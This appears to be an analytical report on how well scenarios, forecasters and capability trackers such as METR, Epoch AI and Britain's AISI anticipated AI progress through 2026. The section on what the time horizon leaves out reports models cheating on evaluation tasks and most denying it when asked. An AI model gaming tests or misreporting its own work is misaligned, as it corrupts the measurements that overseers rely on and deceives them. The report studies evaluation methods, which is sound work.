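The Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios on 15 June 2026, only 14 months after the first full report. It kept the method and made small changes to the uncertainties, such as separating job losses from the use of AI, which raised their number from five to six. But it rewrote all the evidence and replaced all five scenarios.

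Even the slowest scenarios in the 2026 report start with more capable AI than "AI Disappoints" described for 2030. In "AI Disappoints", the AI of 2030 still makes factual mistakes, struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close supervision. The 2026 report says that AI already works with high autonomy and outperforms experts in some fields, and cites a rise from minutes to hours in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In its most advanced scenario, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all mental tasks by 2030. This is now one of the five main scenarios, though it is close to the superintelligence that the 2023 report treated as a wildcard.

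The scenarios were right about which questions mattered but wrong about how fast the answers would change. This suggests the list of uncertainties can stay useful for several years, but the evidence and dates need revising at least once a year, which a unit that takes 15 months to publish cannot do.

### Canada's everyday futures

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025) set out insights about how AI's abilities, adoption and use might develop. The follow-up, *Foresight on AI: Scenarios for an AI-enabled World* (2026), turned these insights into four scenarios, in which AI is everywhere in public places, becomes people's companion and adviser, makes unreliable decisions for institutions, or disrupts work.

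Comics and invented documents, several of them dated 2035, illustrate the scenarios. One is an insurer's letter refunding a customer overcharged by a faulty algorithm. In another, a landlord's software rejects a woman's application because it misread her brother's babysitting visits. These illustrations show more clearly than a table of uncertainties would how someone could be harmed and have nobody to complain to.

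The scenarios are less useful for early warning. They give no probabilities or sequence of events to watch for, so an evaluator would struggle to say when one had come true. Some of the content was also already familiar. In one comic, a company asks workers back after replacing them with AI that does not work well. The Swedish payments company Klarna had announced in 2025 that it would hire people for customer service again after relying heavily on AI.

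The Canadian scenarios also cover a narrower range. None of the four has AI outperforming experts at most mental work, even though the illustrations look ahead to 2035. The British set from the same year includes that possibility for 2030. Policy Horizons may have left it out because it wanted to show effects on daily life, but a Canadian official who read only this report would not be prepared for it.

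### Do scenarios prepare people?

Both governments say that their scenarios are not predictions. The Government Office for Science describes them as a way to test policies against several futures and to challenge assumptions. Its report does not estimate how likely each scenario is. On this view, a scenario that never happens can still be useful if it leads a department to fix a weak plan.

This is a reasonable defence, but it replaces a claim about accuracy with a claim about preparedness, which also needs evidence. The British government reports that departments have used the scenarios widely and keep asking for them, which shows demand but not whether they improved preparedness.

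Research on scenarios gives some support to both sides. In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported field experiments in which experts judged long-term investments before and after working with scenarios. Using several scenarios made the experts more inclined to choose flexible investments, as practitioners hope. But Philip Tetlock, in the same 2005 book that compared experts with simple rules, found that scenario exercises could make forecasts worse. Experts who imagined many possible futures in detail judged each one more likely, and their probabilities added up to well over 100%. The experts most open to different ideas were affected most.

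Leaving out probabilities also makes it harder to decide what to do, since an official cannot apply the cost-loss rule to five unranked scenarios. The official can still choose steps that would help in all of them, and the 2023 report suggests reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it and cooperating with other countries. These are sensible, but most governments would probably have thought of them without the scenarios.

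A government could test whether the scenarios improve preparedness by randomly choosing half of its policy teams to work with them, then asking every team to plan for the same invented events. Judges would score the plans without knowing which teams had used the scenarios. The government could also examine how officials responded to DeepSeek's release, which resembled a scenario that some of them already knew. The records should show whether those officials responded faster or better than colleagues who had never seen the scenario.

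Such a test should include some events that fall outside the scenarios. Rehearsing a set of futures may help people respond to anything unexpected, or it may only help with the futures they rehearsed. Britain had rehearsed for influenza, but its flu plan was little help when it needed to stop a coronavirus from spreading.

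## How far did AI capabilities outrun expert forecasts?

The experts behind Britain's 2023 scenarios expected several big changes years later than they happened, but they gave no probabilities, so it is hard to say how wrong they were. Other groups made numerical forecasts of AI progress, and some of these can now be scored. Most forecasters underestimated AI's technical abilities, sometimes by several years. They were closer on its economic effects, and some well-informed people expected too much.

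### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters with excellent records in earlier contests. They answered 172 questions, first alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. By 2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came about:

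| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even a good forecaster will sometimes give 10% to something that happens, so no single row proves much, but the four together are stronger evidence of poor forecasting. The four events were not independent, because faster progress in language models would make all of them more likely. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. Even without independence, that chance can't be higher than the lowest figure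 in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

The participants did not underestimate new technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they removed only 0.01 million.

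Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid them to predict AI scores on several tests. They expected the best score on MATH to rise from about 7% to 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers improved in the contest's second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

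### What structure did and did not do

The tournament had most of the features that improved accuracy in earlier experiments, including skilled forecasters, teamwork and shared reasoning, so its results are evidence against the idea that structure alone prevents surprise. Structure did help in one way, since the group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than its members' individual forecasts. But most members underestimated AI progress, so the median did too.

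We can't tell from this whether AI researchers would have done better or worse without the tournament, because no similar group answered the same questions in an unstructured way. The institute's only outside comparison was with educated members of the public, who did much worse.

The scoring also covers only questions that somebody had written down, so the tournament provides no evidence about developments that nobody had thought of. The organisers had thought of an Olympiad gold medal and asked about it in 2022, but the participants misjudged when it would happen. A horizon scan would have earned credit simply for listing the medal, but a panel that gave it a 2% chance by 2025 might well have dropped it at the first cut as implausible.

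The results also don't help much in deciding whose warnings to trust. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over the 38 questions, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run.

### Forecasters and trend lines

The institute compared participants' forecasts with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Across all questions, individual participants beat neither rule. There was weak evidence that the group's median beat the no-change rule, but the median did not beat the trend rule.

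These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The comparison doesn't show that the rules would have predicted the AI results. The no-change rule, at least, could not have predicted a record score.

Extending a trend also requires judgment about which curve to use. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the best score was 19% in April 2025 and 41% at the end of that year. Adding the same number of points over the next eight and a half months gives about 62%, while multiplying by the same factor gives about 87%. The score in September 2026 was 94%, much closer to the second figure. But multiplying can't work for long when no score can exceed 100%, and the right curve is easy to choose once the result is known.

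Todd (2026) describes making this mistake in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He was also unsure in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up in progress would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

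Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that a few forecasters built strong records by extrapolating the right trends and taking the results seriously, even when they sounded like science fiction. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described chatbots that write notes to themselves, followed by AI agents. Its technical forecasts held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not.

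Kokotajlo wrote this essay without a panel or a scanning procedure, which counts in favour of expert attention. But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember his essay because so much of it was right. A ministry would have had to pick it out at the time, before knowing how accurate it would be.

### A panel that forecasts every month

The institute now runs a larger and more regular exercise, LEAP (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), which began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. Its first three surveys drew on 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly survey has five or six questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy, and the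 organisers specify in advance how they will decide the answer to each scored question, standards that few horizon scans meet.

LEAP is less good at reaching insiders at leading AI companies, who made up 18% of the experts first targeted for the panel but only 8% of those who took part. The organisers gave these participants extra weight, which hardly changed the results, but this could not add what the missing insiders knew about unreleased models.

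The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with later results. The coding forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the forecast about long tasks comes from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Todd, a member of the panel, supplies most of the other results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
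|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by how long it takes a human expert | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
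| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

AI passed the FrontierMath forecast more than four years early. The programming result looks even more dramatic but is less reliable because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. A score of 33% means the model solved five. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. Both scores are far above the forecast for 2026.

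The forecast for long tasks was almost out of date before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model that doubled the record. Anthropic staff had presumably known for some time how capable the model was.

Despite these misses, the panel's long-range views changed little. In spring 2026 the organisers repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert still did not expect AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work until 2050. The panel may be responding too slowly to the evidence, but such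 small changes aren't obviously unreasonable, because a high test score doesn't show that AI can do a whole job.

Wording can also decide whether a forecast comes true. In the panel's ninth survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, though a minister who wanted to know whether governments were about to intervene would surely have counted it.

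### A 20% forecast and a solved problem

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A year later, OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

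This event alone does not refute the 20% forecast, since events with a 20% probability should happen one time in five. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the panel's 20% forecasts are sound or that such events really happen 60% of the time. The solution is three times as likely on the second view, so the reader should raise the probability of that view from 50% to 75%. Stronger evidence would require many forecasts. For example, if the panel gave ten unrelated events a 20% probability each and its forecasts were sound, the chance of six or more happening would be about 0.6%.

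The timing makes the forecast look somewhat worse. The panel gave a 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, which implies only a 4 or 5% chance within a year if the probability is spread evenly over the months.

But some of the low forecasts were based mainly on the Clay Institute's prize rules rather than on AI's ability. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many participants who gave low probabilities pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. They thought this made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. However, the question required only a credible report from the institute that someone had found a solution, so some participants may have given low numbers because they misread the question's rules.

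Forecasters who gave high probabilities often mentioned a clue that pointed to the right problem. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, which people later identified as Navier–Stokes, perhaps within a year or 18 months. Forecasters who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was nowhere near solving any of these problems. The weak signal was public and part of the panel had seen it, but the panel had difficulty deciding how much to trust a company with an interest in sounding successful.

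Other specialists were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Their median date was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance of it happening before 2030. Their question was stricter, because the AI had to work independently and a journal had to publish the proof.

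### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasts made about a year ahead have been much better balanced. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median answers with scores at the end of 2025.

| Test | Score at the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
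| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were nearly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. They were mostly right to expect rapid progress, including a 20-fold increase in the FrontierMath score. The best FrontierMath score jumped to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so anyone who answered after that had an easier task.

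In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Progress was slower at first than they forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than they had predicted.

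Prominent individuals' forecasts have been further off. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known predictions that it considers settled and counts four as failures. They include the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, so these are not a representative sample of expert forecasts. Todd, by contrast, finds company leaders only slightly too optimistic. By his account, a reader who expected whatever they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

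Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far. Most of their errors were about what AI can do rather than how quickly the rest of the economy would respond.

Experts probably look more pessimistic than they were because people have scored their forecasts before the deadlines. If a forecaster predicts a score of 75% by 2030, a higher score in 2026 can show that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. This bias doesn't affect the 2025 survey, where every question had the same deadline, and that survey shows the smallest errors. Early scoring can't account for the tournament's misses or a FrontierMath score that arrived four years early, but it is a reason to wait before quantifying how often experts underestimate AI.

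### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has since been surprised in the opposite direction. During 2026, its members revised their forecasts about every three months. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's forecasts only slightly.

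On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In the November update, the group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

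Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a factor that high by November below 4%.

The new dates are forecasts, so they don't yet count as evidence that anyone was too slow. They also depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of Anthropic's speed. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times Anthropic's historical rate, and at the low end of that range the new dates would be much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

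If the estimate is about right, though, it is striking that these forecasters, who follow AI for a living, misjudged in August how fast one company would be moving only three months later. Much of the evidence they needed was inside that company.

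## Have those who measure AI capabilities seen the jumps coming?

A few organisations outside the AI companies test important new models and plot the results. This is issue-centred scanning, because the testers choose an ability in advance, such as writing software or breaking into computers, and track how fast it improves. They measured the growth in AI's ability to do software work autonomously months before most governments and newspapers paid attention to it. But analysts who read technical papers noticed DeepSeek's progress before the testers did, and no outside test gave clear warning of the 2026 proofs of famous mathematical problems.

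### How METR times AI

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR's staff, defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR starts by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve, which amounts to:

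probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^k]

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The first figure in the table comes from METR's paper. The others come from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). METR has changed its tasks over this period, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

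| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | About 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a work week |

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have increased in 2024. Extending the seven-month trend by 20 months gives a horizon of about six hours for November 2026, while a four-month trend gives about 27 hours, much closer to a work week. The paper gave good early notice of the direction, but readers who relied on its main trend would have expected far too short a horizon. Faisal reports that, by METR's latest estimate, the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

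Even people close to the data were too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative, and by November the horizon was already around 40 hours.

### What the time horizon leaves out

METR has run short of tasks that are hard enough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set take people 16 hours or longer. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR added longer, more open-ended tasks, but the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

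Cheating can make a result almost meaningless. In June 2026 METR could not give a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had broken the rules on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Other companies' models cheat too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

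The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

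METR's original tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a new test in which models designed AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, though within a year the designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for the newest models. OpenAI reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work its employees give to AI.

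In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure that gap at the stricter standard of 80% success. Horizons estimated from general test scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an estimated horizon of 33 hours would manage about one hour of real research work. The ratio is very rough because it depends on converting one kind of test score into another, but it is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of how much of a job AI can do.

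### An index, a state laboratory and a yearly report

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* improved the index's estimates of uncertainty.

Epoch AI originally set the scale of its index so that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the trend from before GPT-6 Astra. An index like this is less vulnerable to a flaw in any one test, but it leaves out abilities that no benchmark covers, and an official can't tell from a score of 174 what a malicious user could do with the model.

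Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, including some on models that companies have not yet released. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. That change raises the implied growth over a year from about threefold to about sixfold. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were above both trends.

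AISI's task set has the same shortage of long tasks. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the model could do with a higher limit. Its two simulated company networks have no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, warns against reading it as a forecast.

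The International AI Safety Report reviews published research and does no testing. About 100 experts write it, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries. They finished writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024, and it came out on 29 January 2025. In those eight weeks, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, and DeepSeek released R1. Bengio had to add a late note about o3. The organisers then began publishing shorter interim updates, the first two in October and November 2025, before the second edition in February 2026. This shortens the delay, but the report still can't cover an advance before the research it reviews does.

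### Software that works alone

Programmers could see autonomous software agents coming by March 2024, when the start-up Cognition demonstrated Devin. It completed about 14% of the repairs in a standard test, so it was hard to tell whether it was the start of an important development. METR's paper gave a clearer sign a year later because it measured a trend that included Devin's successors.

Specialists noticed quickly, and the journal *Nature* covered METR's paper the week it came out. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. General news coverage took longer. The radio station Coast FM published *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) on its website on 25 February 2026, 11 months after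 METR's paper.

AISI, part of the British government, already had its own evidence that models almost never completed hour-long software tasks in late 2023 but did so more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. It published this evidence in December 2025, nine months after METR's paper. Trackers were clearly the first to measure this change, though people building and using the tools had noticed it too.

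### DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025 the American chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. A week earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

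Evidence of DeepSeek's progress had been public for months before investors reacted in January 2025. Its V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024, and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote about the model's efficient design that month. In November the company showed a preview of R1, and the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder under a headline calling the company a quiet giant. On 26 December DeepSeek released V3 with a technical paper that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure alarmed investors, although it excluded the cost of research and earlier experiments.

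Trackers did less well. In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and suggested that Meta might narrow the gap in 2025. But DeepSeek's R1 came out only four months after the first version of OpenAI's o1. The estimate was an average over past models and was probably accurate for them, but it gave little reason to watch DeepSeek.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, did better. In October 2024 it predicted that an open model would surpass o1 within a year. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) counts R1 as fulfilling this prediction, though the prediction did not specify that the model would be Chinese. The report makes several predictions each year and grades them all, which few scans do.

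Trackers have since begun to study the gap between open and closed models in its own right. AISI found that recent open models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry reports a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Governments now test Chinese models directly, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows. This work gives officials useful warning. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, they can expect anyone to be able to download a model with the same ability in roughly half a year.

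### The proofs of 2026

Before OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, there had been some signs that AI was getting close to such results. The head of Google DeepMind had hinted at one in January 2025, 20 months earlier. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the International AI Safety Report told governments about this in its October update. By early 2026 mathematicians, including Terence Tao, were keeping a public record of AI's contributions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, most of them much less famous than Navier–Stokes.

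These signs suggested that AI would soon do real research in mathematics, but gave little indication of how much. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In December *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the 100 most discussed problems in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

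Epoch AI's FrontierMath test gave at most a general warning. Anyone following the scores in 2026 knew that AI was improving fast at hard problems with known answers, but nobody knew what score would correspond to solving a problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Epoch AI also has a set of unsolved problems, which can record a breakthrough but can't predict when one will come. By October, after the surprise, Stewart (2026) was reporting data in *The Epoch Brief* on AI's growing role in mathematics papers.

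| Development | Earliest useful public sign | Who flagged it, and how | Wider notice | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous software work | METR's trend, March 2025 | Trackers, by timing tasks | AISI's published trend, December 2025; general news, February 2026 | 9–11 months |
| DeepSeek | V2, May 2024 | Specialists, by reading technical papers and prices | January 2025 | About 8 months |
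| Mathematical proofs | DeepMind's hint, January 2025 | A company insider, then some forecasters | September 2026 | 20 months from a vague hint; almost none from outside tests |

The lead times probably make the early observers look better than they were, because we now know which signs mattered. In May 2024 several Chinese companies were releasing cheap models, and a scanner who flagged them all would have been right about DeepSeek and wrong about most of the others. No one recorded which technical results excited specialists that year but had no later impact, so we can't say how reliable their attention was.

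### What the companies know first

OpenAI made the October manuscripts with a model it had not released. An internal Anthropic model found the proof behind *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Outside scanners could not have tested either model. They could see the results only after publication, when the ability had already existed for weeks or months.

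People outside a lab can also miss a change of pace because they don't see its unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. When the internal models were included, progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index looked about 1.9 times as fast as in earlier years.

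A careful reader might have been less surprised by METR's study of Anthropic, because six weeks earlier the company's public documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Even attentive specialists gave this estimate too little weight. Ryan Greenblatt, whose figures for 2025 showed a more modest change, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

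METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the benefits and limits of voluntary access. METR's researchers saw internal test scores, data on computing power and forecasts for a future model, and they interviewed staff. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR could say where the removals affected its findings, so readers learn what it concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

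### What outsiders may learn by law or agreement

AISI tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with companies. It tested Mythos Preview this way and later received a newer version that completed a simulated attack no model had finished before. Such access gives a government a head start over the public, but it doesn't help much if the company has already used the model internally for months. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

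California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, goes a little further. Normally every three months, large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The public does not see these summaries, and their quality depends on what the company chose to assess.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass a set amount of training computation. The Commission may therefore hear of a large model before its release. But training computation is only a rough guide to a model's ability, and it becomes less reliable when methods such as DeepSeek's make training more efficient.

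The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which comes closer to a warning office. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must give reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or test the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies that break the rules.

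No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December 2026, but the Act doesn't require alerts to be published, so the panel could have sent one privately. The panel cannot inspect a company itself. It can ask the Commission to request information, but only if it already has some reason for suspicion. For an unreleased model, that reason would probably have to come from an employee, a leak or something the company had published.

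### Can tests reveal an ability nobody listed?

Critics of capability tracking object that a benchmark covers only the abilities its designers thought of. Nobody can plot a trend for an ability that has no test, and a single famous chart may draw attention away from everything else. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. But The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the benchmark's tasks are limited to programming and AI research.

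Supporters can reply that a broad index may show a general speed-up before anyone knows which abilities it will produce. There is some evidence for this. In December 2025, nine months before the Navier–Stokes solution, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index had been rising by about 15 points a year, up from about 8. But Epoch dated the change to around April 2024, about 20 months before it reported it.

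Some delay in detecting a faster trend is unavoidable. Suppose the time horizon starts doubling every four months instead of every seven, and the estimate for any one model could be wrong by a factor of two. The new trend will take about nine months to reach twice the level of the old one. Before then, a high score could reflect either a faster trend or an unusually good model. AISI faced this problem with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and sensibly said it could not tell which.

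*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a deeper objection, that showing progress has accelerated requires a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. No scale of AI ability has this property, so a curve can bend because of the scale's design. This weakens claims that AI is improving exactly twice as fast as before. It matters less for the observation that models now complete tasks they used to fail, which is often enough for a warning.

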